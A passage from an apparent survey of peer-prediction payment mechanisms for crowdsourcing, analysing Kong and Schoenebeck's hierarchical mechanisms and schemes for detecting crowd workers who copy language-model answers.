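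Theorem 3.7 also guarantees a weaker property than the one the impossibility theorems rule out. Gao and colleagues ask whether the truthful equilibrium is the best one for workers, whereas potency only makes prudence an equilibrium. Another equilibrium can pay much more. Suppose all ten graders look only at the essay's length, rate its quality "good" if it is long, and leave the lower levels blank. The requester sees perfect agreement about quality and has no lower-level reports to condition on. Each grader earns 423.86 × 0.6931, or about 294 points, for 1 unit of effort, and none can gain by changing strategy alone.

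This equilibrium is fragile because no grader gains by entering length as quality. The formula scores all her reports together, so she would earn the same 294 points by entering it as length. If even one grader does so and the requester uses that report, the apparent agreement about quality adds no information beyond the reported length, and the other nine earn almost nothing. The requester can prevent this by measuring length independently or by hiring some graders only to skim. Otherwise, the scheme depends on workers labelling their signals honestly when they have nothing to lose by doing so.

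Uninformative equilibria can also pay more than truthful ones in at least one of the mechanisms that Kong and Schoenebeck build on the paradigm, their version for single questions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), which adapts the paradigm to scientific conferences, notes this problem.

### Errors in the costs and coefficients

The cheapest coefficients leave no margin for error in estimating effort. If reading takes a low-cost grader 5.5 units of effort instead of 5, her pay doesn't cover her effort and she does best by doing nothing. Such an error about just one of the two low-cost graders is enough to stop all the work, because once that grader stops, the other has no peer at the quality level and stops too.

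Multiplying all the coefficients by 1.2 would raise the total cost to 12 and keep both graders reading as long as their effort stayed below about 5.77. Beyond that, they would switch to judging only the writing, which at these rates pays slightly more than the 2 units of effort it takes. Setting the coefficients too high only raises the cost, but it can raise it a lot. If the coefficients are slightly more than twice the cheapest ones, reading pays more than 10 and becomes worthwhile for the high-cost graders too. The total cost then jumps from 20 to 100. The requester gets ten careful readings instead of two, but may not have wanted that many.

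Misjudging how accurately people read is an even bigger problem for the requester. If careful readers judge quality correctly 65% of the time rather than 70%, the conditional quality term falls from 0.0115 to about 0.0046, because both the grader's and the peer's verdicts are noisier. With the original coefficients, a careful grader then earns about 2.1 instead of 5, so nobody works. To restore the incentive to read, the requester would have to roughly triple α_q. A requester is unlikely to know readers' accuracy to within five percentage points before collecting any reports, especially without trusted answers to measure it against.

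*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* shows how one might set the coefficients in practice. Reviewers score each paper on five criteria, ranked from least to most demanding: clarity of the writing, reproducibility of the results, correctness of the claims, value of the contribution, and overall quality. They have to score all five, as conferences already require, so a reviewer who stops early guesses the rest. A linear program then finds the cheapest coefficients at which each further criterion adds more to a reviewer's expected pay than to her effort.

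This condition is stricter than Kong and Schoenebeck's, which compares only the top level with the alternatives. In the essay example, it would raise the pay of a grader who needs little effort from 5 to about 5.66, because judging the length would have to earn enough by itself to justify 1 unit of effort. The conference scheme also allows separate coefficients for each reviewer, so a requester could pay slow readers more than fast ones. But the requester would need to know each reviewer's effort at every level and how much each criterion adds to expected pay.

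Kong and Schoenebeck leave matching the coefficients to actual effort for future work. Liu and Chen's *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) takes a related approach in a simpler setting, where each task has two possible answers and workers choose whether to make an effort. The requester doesn't know how much effort costs different workers, but learns about those costs by setting them tasks repeatedly. A worker's pay depends on matching a random peer's answer, and at any given payment, only workers whose effort costs are below some threshold make the effort. With a hierarchy, the requester would have to learn a separate cost for each level and how much information each level adds.

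## Mechanisms that compute these payments from reports

Kong and Schoenebeck use the Hierarchical Mutual Information Paradigm to derive three mechanisms that a requester could run using only workers' reports. Multi-HMIM (HMIM stands for Hierarchical Mutual Information Mechanism) counts how often workers' reports match on a small number of tasks. A learning-based version estimates the distributions from a very large number of tasks. Single-HMIM uses only one question, so the workers themselves must supply probabilities.

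### Multi-HMIM: a known hierarchy and few tasks

In Multi-HMIM, the requester knows how the signals rank and gives each worker a random batch of at least two tasks. For each task, the worker reports the method she used and its result, and she can add results for the other methods. For example, a student who has read an essay reports its quality and can also report on the writing and the length, while one who has only skimmed it can leave the quality blank or guess. The requester compares other workers' reports with a worker's report at a given level only if she says she worked at that level or above, so admitted guesses are never used as a reference. Her pay doesn't depend on which method she names, so she has no reason to lie about it, but no strong reason to be honest either.

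The scoring extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which rewards matches on the same task and subtracts matches on different tasks. Multi-HMIM applies that rule only to tasks on which the peer reported the same low-effort signals. In the invented example below, Bob has read six essays. The last two columns show Ann's quality verdicts, first if she reads the essays and then if she skims them and enters her opinion of the writing instead.

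| Essay | Bob: writing | Bob: quality | Ann reads | Ann skims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | good | good |
| 2 | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 3 | good | bad | bad | good |
| 4 | good | good | good | good |
| 5 | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 6 | good | good | bad | good |

To score Ann's verdicts on quality, the algorithm draws an essay at random, say essay 4. Bob found it well written, so the algorithm keeps only the four of the six essays that he found well written (1, 3, 4 and 6). For each essay it keeps, Ann earns 1 if her quality verdict matches Bob's. She also loses 1 if her quality verdict on one randomly chosen essay from this group matches Bob's on a different one.

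If Ann reads the essays, she matches Bob on three of the four and earns 3. Five of the 12 possible pairs of different essays also match, so the four subtractions reduce her payment by 4 × 5/12 = 1.67 on average, leaving 1.33. If she skims and calls all four essays "good", she still matches Bob on three and earns 3, but nine of the 12 pairs now match. The subtractions then average 4 × 9/12 = 3, so her average payment is 0.

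Without the sorting, Ann would earn 0.40 per essay whether she reads or skims, because either way she matches Bob on five of the six essays and on 13 of the 30 pairs. If the algorithm had drawn essay 2 or 5, she would have scored zero either way, because she and Bob call both essays bad.

The requester doubles this score and multiplies it by the coefficient for the level. If Ann's and Bob's signals are positively correlated, the result is an unbiased estimate of the total-variation form of conditional mutual information. Because the correlation is positive, the requester knows the sign of every gap between probabilities and doesn't have to estimate absolute values.

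Two tasks are enough in principle, but will often produce no payment for quality. The algorithm draws its essay from the whole class, and a student scores zero unless at least two of her own essays match it in length and writing. If these signals divide the class into four equal groups, a student who grades three essays has enough matches only 16% of the time, while one who grades ten has enough 76% of the time. The requester can raise the coefficients to keep average pay high enough, but most students who grade three essays will still get nothing for quality.

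### What the match counts assume

Like earlier multi-task mechanisms, Multi-HMIM assumes that a worker expects the same from every task before she looks at them. This assumption is easier to satisfy in Multi-HMIM because Kong and Schoenebeck can treat a tempting wrong answer as a signal that takes little effort to get.

The positive-correlation assumption is that when a worker sees a signal, a peer is more likely to have seen the same signal and less likely to have seen any other. This must hold within every group of tasks that share the same lower-level signals, but a worker doesn't have to believe she is in the majority. The assumption is reasonable for verdicts of "good" or "bad" but doubtful for five-point grades. Multi-HMIM, unlike Correlated Agreement, counts only exact matches.

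Conditional independence means that a worker's signal at each level contains everything she knows about a peer's signal at that level. For example, once a student has judged the writing, her view of the quality should not further help her predict a peer's judgment of the writing. The essay model does not quite satisfy this, because judging quality raises the writing term from 0.2218 to 0.2259.

This failure can make a dishonest report earn more than an honest one. If nobody has reported on the writing, the algorithm has nothing to sort by and compares all the essays. A careful reader then earns 0.08 per essay by reporting her verdict on quality, but 0.096 by entering her opinion of the writing instead. Once the algorithm sorts by her peers' reports on the writing, the honest verdict earns more, at 0.062 per essay against 0.035.

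By Theorem 4.9, under these assumptions, a worker does best to be honest if she believes that everyone else either reports honestly or leaves levels blank. If the coefficients are also potent, being prudent is her best choice when others are prudent. The proof about effort also assumes that a worker's best guess at a level she hasn't reached is positively correlated with the true signal. The honesty guarantee is weaker than the paradigm's, under which honesty is best whatever others do. For example, if Bob reversed all his verdicts, Ann's honest ones would earn her a negative score.

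Paying by total variation also costs more in the essay model. Under total variation, a skimmer who guesses the quality earns 56% of what a careful reader earns, compared with 36% under Shannon's measure. Careful reading takes a low-cost grader 3 more units of effort than skimming, so the mechanism has to pay her about 6.84 per essay instead of 5. The total for the two low-cost graders rises from 10 to 13.7.

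At these rates a skimmer earns 3.84, just below the 4 units of effort a high-cost grader needs to judge the writing. If the requester overpays by more than about 4%, all eight high-cost graders will start judging the writing, and the total will jump to about 46.

### Reading only some of the essays

The paradigm's convexity argument also applies to a student who reads half of her essays and skims the rest. With total variation, the gaps between probabilities in her combined reports are the averages of the gaps for the two kinds of work. Because the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values, her pay is at most the average of what she would earn by reading everything and by skimming everything. Her effort is the average of what those two strategies would require.

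The argument assumes that a student decides which essays to read before seeing them. In Kong and Schoenebeck's model, workers choose their methods based on their prior beliefs alone, so the proof doesn't cover a student who skims the whole pile and then reads only the essays that puzzle her.

### The learning-based version: an unknown hierarchy and many tasks

If the requester doesn't know how the signals rank, the learning-based version infers their ranking from the reports. Each worker uses one method on all her tasks and submits her list of answers. She can also submit lists for other methods, such as the grades she would give based on the writing alone. Workers can give the methods any names, because the requester ignores them.

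The requester estimates the mutual information between every two lists and puts lists in the same cluster if the mutual information between every pair exceeds a cut-off. One cluster ranks above another if a worker whose own list is in the first also supplied a list in the second. No single worker has to know the whole hierarchy. If one grader supplies lists for quality and writing, and another supplies lists for writing and length, the requester can link all three. The requester then sets the coefficients by a fixed rule and pays by the paradigm's formula, using the estimated distributions. To calculate a worker's pay, the requester learns the clusters from everyone else's reports.

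Honesty remains a dominant strategy even if the clusters are wrong. Suppose the requester mistakes a list of writing grades for quality grades and compares Ann's reports with it. By the data-processing inequality, Ann cannot increase the information her signals carry about that list by altering them, so she still cannot gain by doing so. She also cannot change which list the requester uses, because the requester chooses it without using her reports.

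She will report honestly but may lose her incentive to make an effort. If the list is really about writing, reading for quality increases the information her reports give about it by only about 2%, from 0.2218 to 0.2259.

To rule out wrong clusters, Kong and Schoenebeck assume that any two lists from the same method share more information than the cut-off, and that any two lists from different methods share less. Their own essay model violates this assumption, because the shared information is only 0.0129 between two lists of quality grades but 0.0185 between a list of quality grades and a list of writing grades. Quality grades are so noisy that another person's writing grade predicts them better than another person's quality grade does.

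Therefore, no cut-off can separate the levels correctly. A cut-off below 0.0129 merges quality with writing. A cut-off between 0.0185 and 0.2218 keeps the writing lists together but puts each careful reader in a separate cluster, so the requester sees several top levels instead of one.

A single worker can also distort the ranking. If she submits coin tosses as her own list and honest grades for writing as an extra list, the coin tosses form a cluster that ranks above writing. She neither gains nor loses by doing this.

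The mechanism also needs far more tasks than most workers could do. Suppose the requester estimates the quality term from 100 essays, split into four equal groups by length and writing. A worker who tosses a coin for each essay will appear to share about 0.02 with a peer's quality grades by chance, which is more than the 0.0115 that careful reading adds. Reducing this error to a tenth of the true figure would take about 1,700 essays.

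Theorem 4.13 avoids the problem by assuming that the requester can calculate the information exactly. It then guarantees dominant truthfulness for similar tasks. With the gap assumption and a potent rule for the coefficients, it also guarantees that the mechanism is potent and that it finds the correct hierarchy and the top-level answers if workers are prudent. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their analysis requires infinitely many tasks. Later results, such as those of Aznag and colleagues, show that a requester can estimate only a few measures of information without bias from a small, fixed number of tasks.

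### Single-HMIM: one question

When there is only one question, the requester can't estimate any distribution by counting reports. So Single-HMIM asks each worker for her signals at the level she reached and below, and for a forecast of what others will report at her level. She can also forecast reports at the other levels. As in Multi-HMIM, the requester must know the hierarchy.

A worker's pay has two parts, a prediction score and an information score. The prediction score applies a proper scoring rule to each of her forecasts, using another worker's report at that level as the outcome. The information score penalises her if her forecasts differ from those of another worker who reported the same signals. It is zero if the forecasts agree or if nobody else reported the same signals.

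Take the question about Africa, with Florida and Maine as the only options. The lower level is what a worker would guess, and the upper level is what she finds on a map. Suppose workers who would guess Florida have the following beliefs.

| Chance that another worker | Has only guessed | Has looked and found Maine | Has looked and found Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses Florida | 90% | 90% | 90% |
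| finds Maine on the map | 10% | 91% | 1% |

Under the logarithmic rule, a worker who hasn't looked at a map expects a score of −0.33 for her forecast of the map result. Looking first raises her expected score to −0.08. If looking takes effort worth 2 points, the requester must multiply the score by at least 8.2 for the gain of 0.24 to offset that effort.

The logarithmic rule needs an added constant here, although a constant usually doesn't affect incentives. Without it, looking at the map would lower a worker's pay, because a worker who has only guessed can leave the map forecast blank and score zero, while one who has looked must make the forecast and expects to score −0.08. Adding the logarithm of the number of options, here 0.69, raises the expected score of every honest forecast to at least zero, so workers have no reason to leave any blank.

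The penalty discourages workers from misreporting their signals. Suppose a geographer finds Maine but reports Florida. If she keeps her honest forecast of 91% for Maine, the requester may compare her with someone who really found Florida and forecast 1% for Maine. The penalty is then 2.33 times the coefficient times the weight on the information score. If she also changes her forecast to 1%, she avoids the penalty, but her expected prediction score falls from −0.30 to −4.19. Telling the truth gives her the best possible result on both parts.

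This works only if workers share a common prior and those with different signals make different forecasts. If two geographers both find Maine but one forecasts 91% and the other 70%, the second can lose 0.13 before weighting, even though both are honest. The requester can limit this harm by giving the penalty a small weight, but that also weakens the incentive to report signals honestly.

If only one worker looks at the map, there is no outcome against which to score her upper-level forecast, and nobody else has reported the same signals. Her pay then depends only on how well she predicted the guesses, so she earns the same as someone who guessed. A geographer who already knows about Maine loses nothing by reporting what she knows, whereas output agreement would have cost her money. But a worker who doesn't know the answer and expects nobody else to look at the map has no reason to look at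 it herself.

Theorem 5.6 states that, with a common prior, honesty is strictly best for a worker who believes others are honest. With potent coefficients, the mechanism is also potent. But honesty is not a dominant strategy, and workers can earn more in an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone claims, without looking, to have found Florida on the map and forecasts that everyone else will claim the same, all the forecasts are perfect, so each worker scores 0 for the upper-level forecast instead of an average of −0.08.

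### How the three compare

All three mechanisms need potent coefficients to reward effort, so the requester has to know roughly how much work each level takes.

| | Multi-HMIM | Learning-based version | Single-HMIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester must know | The hierarchy | A cut-off that separates the levels | The hierarchy |
| Tasks needed | At least two per worker | Infinitely many, in the proof | One |
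| Workers report | Methods and answers | Lists of answers | Answers and forecasts |
| Honesty is best | If others are honest or leave blanks | Whatever others do | If others are honest and share a prior |
| Main weak point | Counts only exact matches, and often pays nothing for quality when batches are small | Noise and wrong clusters | Differing priors penalise honest workers, and copying can pay more |

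For a course with a few essays per student, Multi-HMIM is the only realistic choice of the three, preferably with two possible verdicts and one low-effort signal to sort by. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest a similar simplification, with two levels that differ in how much time they take. They add that a machine-learning system could supply the lower level, so the requester needn't ask workers for it. Low-effort signals can also include stereotypes about race or sex. Kong and Schoenebeck propose using the approach to make crowdsourcing fairer, presumably by paying workers only for what they add to such stereotypes.

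### Stated limits and later versions

Kong and Schoenebeck note that Multi-HMIM requires the hierarchy to be common knowledge among the workers, and that better-informed workers may not always know what less-informed ones will say. Single-HMIM still needs forecasts, which they hope to make optional in some cases. A worker might instead name the answer she expects to be most common, if it differs from her own. They call real-world experiments a key next step and note that these would need a suitable user interface.

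No published experiment appears to have paid people by any of the three mechanisms. Kong and colleagues explain that such an experiment is difficult because workers must either do several tasks or report whole probability distributions, which takes considerable effort. In their own experiments, they tested a related assumption about who can predict whom, asked less of workers, and did not use the 2018 payments.

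The most detailed adaptation is H-DIPP, the reviewing scheme in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, which is meant to fix Single-HMIM's uninformative equilibria. Three reviewers score a paper and then play a prediction game. For each criterion, Alice forecasts Bob's score, sees Charlie's score, and revises her forecast. She earns more if both forecasts are accurate, and also if Bob's score helps Charlie predict hers. For example, if Charlie gives Alice's actual score a 40% chance at first and 50% after seeing Bob's, Alice earns ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 before weighting. The scheme pays in credits, which reviewers can spend on having their own papers reviewed.

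If nobody makes any effort, Bob's score doesn't help Charlie predict Alice's, and reviewers earn at most zero on average. With suitable coefficients, careful, honest reviewing earns more. But it is not a dominant strategy, and some form of collusion might earn even more. The workload is also considerable. With five criteria, each reviewer must make 15 entries per paper, ten of them probability forecasts. The scheme is only theoretical so far, and the paper leaves the final evaluation to experiments.

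Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use the idea of conditioning on easily obtained information to score written reviews. The information comes from a summary of the item under review, such as a paper's abstract, so reviewers have nothing extra to report. They tested the scores on existing reviews rather than on people working for pay.

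Lehmann considers complexity a main reason why mechanisms of this kind have so little evidence behind them, because they are hard to explain to participants. A grader in Multi-HMIM would have to understand why a match on one essay earns money, why a match across two essays costs money, and why some of her essays don't count. Otherwise she can only take the requester's word that careful, honest work pays best, as participants did in most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum.

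## Workers who submit a language model's answers

A language model's answer is a cheap signal in the strict sense because a worker can get it by pasting the task into a chatbot, it changes from task to task, and other workers who use a similar model get much the same answer. These workers only have to ask the same question for their answers to agree, whereas students who grade by length must first settle on length as the feature to grade.

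*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the standard tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. It found that submitting a model's output instead of one's own work was feasible and profitable, although some models did much better than others. Workers who use a model may save attention more than time. In a survey experiment in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), participants who seemed to be using a model took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

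The same experiment shows how alike the answers can be. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected model users, 16 named a scientist, and Alan Turing came up six times. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

### How common it is

Most of the recent measurements come from surveys with written answers, because pasting text leaves traces that clicking on an option does not. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted into every open question, or who admitted using a model. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform for researchers, and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators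 may have run many accounts.

Estimates of how many Prolific participants use a language model vary with the method. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit on model use, since people also copy text for other reasons. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants described by Stanford's business school, about a third said they had used a model for open-ended answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a model, and 14 of those 44 cited close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign.

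Some software can now complete a whole survey without a person. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his co-authors looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents. They flagged 11–16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% on every other platform, but the flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed the tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have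 been less attentive than people with a researcher in the room.

None of these figures measures how often workers copy a model's answers to multiple-choice tasks, which most of the payment rules in this literature are designed for. Xu and Malkin's results suggest that some participants pasted in a model's text for the open questions but clicked carelessly through the rest. All the commercial models the researchers tried passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, but only 67% of the suspected model users did, compared with 91% of the other participants.

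Asking people not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked for apparent AI use, but they had flagged only four without the request. With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants apparently still used a model, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

Analysing the text of answers is also becoming less reliable. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors catch simple uses of a model but do little better than chance against agents that play a consistent persona. A requester who collects only labels such as "toxic" or "harmless" has no text to analyse.

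### Grouping tasks by the model's answer

Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms rely on careful workers to report the low-effort signal as well as their own judgement. This doesn't suit copied answers, because someone who reads a comment carefully may not know how a model would label it. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on copied labels, drop the assumption that workers' signals form a hierarchy. Instead, the requester asks a model to label the tasks and uses its labels to score the workers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) applies a similar idea to written answers, measuring how closely each one resembles models' answers to the same questions.

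The payment is a version of Correlated Agreement, which rewards two workers for agreeing on the same task and subtracts their agreement on different tasks. The requester first sorts the tasks into groups by the model's label, then compares tasks only within a group. If P(k) is the share of tasks that the model labels k, a worker's expected score is

Σ P(k) × [ agreement on the same task in group k − agreement on different tasks in group k ].

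Within a group, the model's label is the same for every task, so a worker who copies it gives the same answer throughout the group. The subtraction then cancels everything she earns.

Suppose half the comments in a set are toxic, careful workers are right 80% of the time, and a model is right 70% of the time. The model always gives the same label to the same comment, and its mistakes are unrelated to the workers'.

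| What the two workers do | Score without groups | Score with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Both read the comments | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Both copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |
| One reads, the other copies | 0.12 | 0 |

Grouping also makes it cheaper to reward effort. Without groups, a worker whose peers all read earns 0.18 by reading and 0.12 by copying, a difference of 0.06. If reading takes effort worth 2 points, the requester has to multiply scores by about 33 to make up for it. With groups, the difference is 0.15, so a multiplier of about 13 is enough.

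With more than two possible answers, the requester also has to work out separately for each group which pairs of answers count as agreement.

### When honesty earns the most

Models usually give somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice, so the requester's label won't always match the one a worker copied. Zhang and colleagues state two conditions under which this mismatch does little harm. First, a copied label must add almost no information about the truth once the requester's label is known. Second, two workers' copied labels must provide almost no information about each other once both the truth and the requester's label are known.

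If both conditions hold exactly, no combination of strategies earns more than honesty. If they hold only approximately, a dishonest strategy can gain at most

n² × (ε + ε₁ + ε₂) + n³ × (ε₁ + ε₂),

where n is the number of possible answers, ε₁ and ε₂ are the two workers' departures from the first condition, and ε is the departure from the second. This limit is loose. With two possible answers and departures of only 0.02, it allows a gain of 0.56, which is more than the highest score anyone can get, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

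A weaker condition is enough if workers use only what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies. A worker using one reports honestly on some tasks and copies the model or answers at random on the rest, but her own judgement of a task doesn't affect which she does. Workers then earn the most by being honest if, within the groups, two careful workers' judgements share more information than two copied labels do, and more than a copied label shares with a careful judgement.

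Suppose the model in the example gives something other than its usual label 10% of the time, independently each time someone asks. With groups, two workers who copy it now earn 0.12 each, a copier paired with a reader earns 0.03, and two readers earn 0.16 each. Copying now earns something, which the strong conditions don't allow, but reading still earns more.

### Combining one's own judgement with the model's

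Workers can sometimes earn more than they would by answering honestly if they form their own judgement and then combine it with the language model's label. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which careful workers match on 90% of tasks and earn 0.28. If they answer "harmless" only when their own judgement and the copied label are both "harmless", they match on every task and earn 0.32. However, the example breaks an assumption of their theoretical model, because a worker's judgement predicts her copied label even once the truth is known.

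A simpler example avoids that flaw. Suppose the workers all use one model and the requester uses another. In one group of tasks, careful workers always agree and find 70% of the comments harmless. The workers' model gives every worker the same label for a given comment and labels 80% of the comments harmless, and its labels are unrelated to the workers' own judgements.

| How both workers answer | Comments called harmless | Score |
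|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 70% | 0.42 |
| Copied label | 80% | 0.32 |
| "Toxic" if either is "toxic" | 56% | 0.49 |

Workers' answers always match under all three strategies. The combined answers earn the most because they divide the comments most evenly, which makes agreement by chance least likely. The weaker condition holds here, since honest answers earn more than copied ones, but it doesn't prevent workers from earning more by submitting combined answers.

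Zhang and colleagues regard such strategies as complex and impractical, and few workers would do all the reading and then calculate how best to distort their answers. But people who see a model's suggestion often blend it with their own view without meaning to cheat. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which those who saw a model's suggested labels moved their answers strongly towards those labels. A worker who follows the model only when she is unsure isn't using a naive strategy either, because whether she copies depends on her own impression of the task.

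### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on two sets of human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the second, Prolific workers rated on a five-point scale which answer was better in each of 10,461 pairs written by language models. Two ordinary workers and two experts judged each pair. The researchers then had each of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, label the same tasks three times. Two sets of each model's labels stood in for workers who copy from a model, and the third stood in for the requester's.

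The strong conditions generally failed. Even when all three labels came from the same model, the copied labels usually still shared information within the groups. The weaker condition held in nearly every comparison, provided the requester used the same model as the copier. Before grouping, for instance, GPT-4's preference labels were more informative about an expert's rating than another expert's rating was, but after grouping they were less informative.

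The one exception was also GPT-4 on the preference data. Within the groups, the total-variation figure was 0.256 for two copies of GPT-4's labels and 0.225 for two human workers, so workers could earn more if they all copied GPT-4 than if they all did the work.

To test whether the score could identify cheaters, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers with three kinds of simulated cheaters, each making up at most 20% of the workers. The first kind copied a model's answers on every task, the second answered at random, and the third gave the most common label on 90% of tasks and guessed on the others.

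They measured success by the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve shows, for every cut-off score, what share of cheaters a requester would catch and what share of honest workers they would wrongly accuse. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means every honest worker outscores every cheater, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

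The table gives the average AUC when the copiers used GPT-4. The figure in brackets is the 10th percentile of the AUC across trials, which differed in their mix of cheaters. Dawid and Skene's algorithm estimates each worker's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among workers' answers.

| Labels | Correlated Agreement without groups | Dawid and Skene's algorithm | Correlated Agreement with groups |
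|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Grouping made a large difference only for preferences, where the ungrouped score sometimes did worse than a coin toss, ranking cheaters above honest workers. When the copiers used weaker models on the preference data, Dawid and Skene's algorithm did slightly better than the grouped score in most cases, possibly because those models' labels differed enough from people's to stand out anyway. With GPT-3.5, for example, it scored 0.96 against 0.91.

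The preference result is consistent with the failure of even the weaker condition for GPT-4 on preferences, because at most a fifth of the simulated workers copied a model and the score mostly compared copiers with people. The experiment is good evidence that a requester can find a minority of copiers, but it doesn't show that paying by the score would stop a whole crowd from copying, and nobody in it was paid that way. Real copiers might also change their prompts, edit the answers or copy only the difficult tasks.

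The requester needs a model's label for only some of the tasks. Labelling half of them was enough to beat the ungrouped score in all but one of the combinations tested, and sometimes a fifth was enough. Choosing the right model matters more. When the requester and the copier used different models, the copied labels often remained informative about people's answers even within the groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a requester who isn't sure which model workers use should calculate the score once for each likely model and keep the lowest result. This worked well in a test where copiers used one of two models and the requester had both. If every copier used a different model, their labels would agree less with each other, and older methods could detect them as outliers.

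### When the model is as good as the workers

Zhang and colleagues assume that the requester wants human judgement, and they warn that the score could reward the wrong answers if models become much more accurate than people. The models they tested are now old, and that risk is already a practical concern on some tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The 165 crowd workers they hired agreed with the researchers much less often. People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that unclear texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement.

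Where a model is always right, grouping can penalize experts. An expert who is also always right gives the same answer to every task in a group, so she scores zero, as does a worker who copies the model. Workers who share a popular misconception can earn more. If the model correctly answers that Maine is the state closest to Africa, a geographer who writes Maine adds nothing to that answer, while people who write Florida and make similar mistakes on other questions agree in a way that the model's labels don't explain. A requester who wants facts and has such a model hardly needs the workers. The score makes more sense for preferences, where the requester is trying to learn each person's own opinion.

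A more accurate model makes effort harder to reward, even if it still makes some mistakes. If the model in the earlier example were right 95% of the time instead of 70%, and the requester didn't group the tasks, a worker whose peers all read would earn 0.27 by copying the model and only 0.18 by reading. Grouping the tasks would reduce the score for copying to zero, but it would also reduce the score for reading to 0.034. The requester would then have to multiply scores by at least 58 to compensate for effort worth 2 points.

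Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a related result for workers who check an AI system's suggestions. If catching all the system's errors takes effort worth 2 points per task, and the system is wrong on 10% of tasks, the requester must pay at least 20 points per correct answer, because effort changes the answer only one time in ten. If the system is wrong on 1%, the requester must pay at least 200, and a worker who accepts every suggestion still collects 198 per task on average. Yin and colleagues show that the necessary payment grows without limit as the system improves, for any rule that depends only on how accurate the answers are, including rules that check accuracy by comparing workers with one another.

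Their remedy is for the requester to deliberately show a wrong suggestion on, say, 10% of tasks and pay a bonus of at least 20 points for each one that a worker corrects. Careful workers then earn an average of at least 2 points per task from the bonuses, however accurate the system normally is, while workers who accept every suggestion earn no bonus. As with other spot checks, workers must not be able to recognise these tasks. The method is easiest when the requester supplies the AI system. If workers consult their own chatbots, the requester has to find tasks that those chatbots get wrong, which may make the set of tasks less representative.

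## Scoring written answers and reasons by what they help others predict

Most payment rules for labels count how often two answers match, but written answers rarely match word for word, even when they describe the same flaw. One reviewer may write that a proof assumes its own conclusion, and another that the main argument is circular. Workers can also withhold more from a written answer. A reviewer who has found the flaw can save time by writing "the proof is unconvincing" and leaving out the reason. Several recent schemes therefore measure whether one answer makes another easier to predict, and one pays people specifically for giving reasons.

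### Paying for a better forecast

Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, divide the work among three people. A source and a target each answer the question. A forecaster, whom Schoenebeck and Yu call the expert, predicts the target's answer once before and once after seeing the source's answer. The source's pay depends on how much the forecast improves. H-DIPP, the conference reviewing scheme, uses the same three roles.

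Suppose Alice gives a 50% chance that Carol will approve of an essay. She learns that Bob approved and raises her forecast to 80%. If Carol does approve, the logarithmic score improves by

ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47.

If Carol disapproves, the score falls by 0.92. When 80% is the right forecast, Bob's answer improves the score by 0.19 on average. If he had lied and moved Alice's forecast to 20%, he would lose 0.64 on average. If he approves of every essay and Alice knows it, his answer doesn't change her forecast and he gains nothing.

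In the full payment rule, Bob receives the score of the second forecast minus three times the score of the first, and Alice receives the sum of the two scores. Together they earn twice the improvement from the first forecast to the second. Without the factor of three, the group could earn more if everyone gave the same predictable answer, because Alice's forecasts would then be perfect. Bob and Carol swap roles at random, so both have a reason to be honest. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, and that the three earn more in total than under any other strategies except consistent relabelling.

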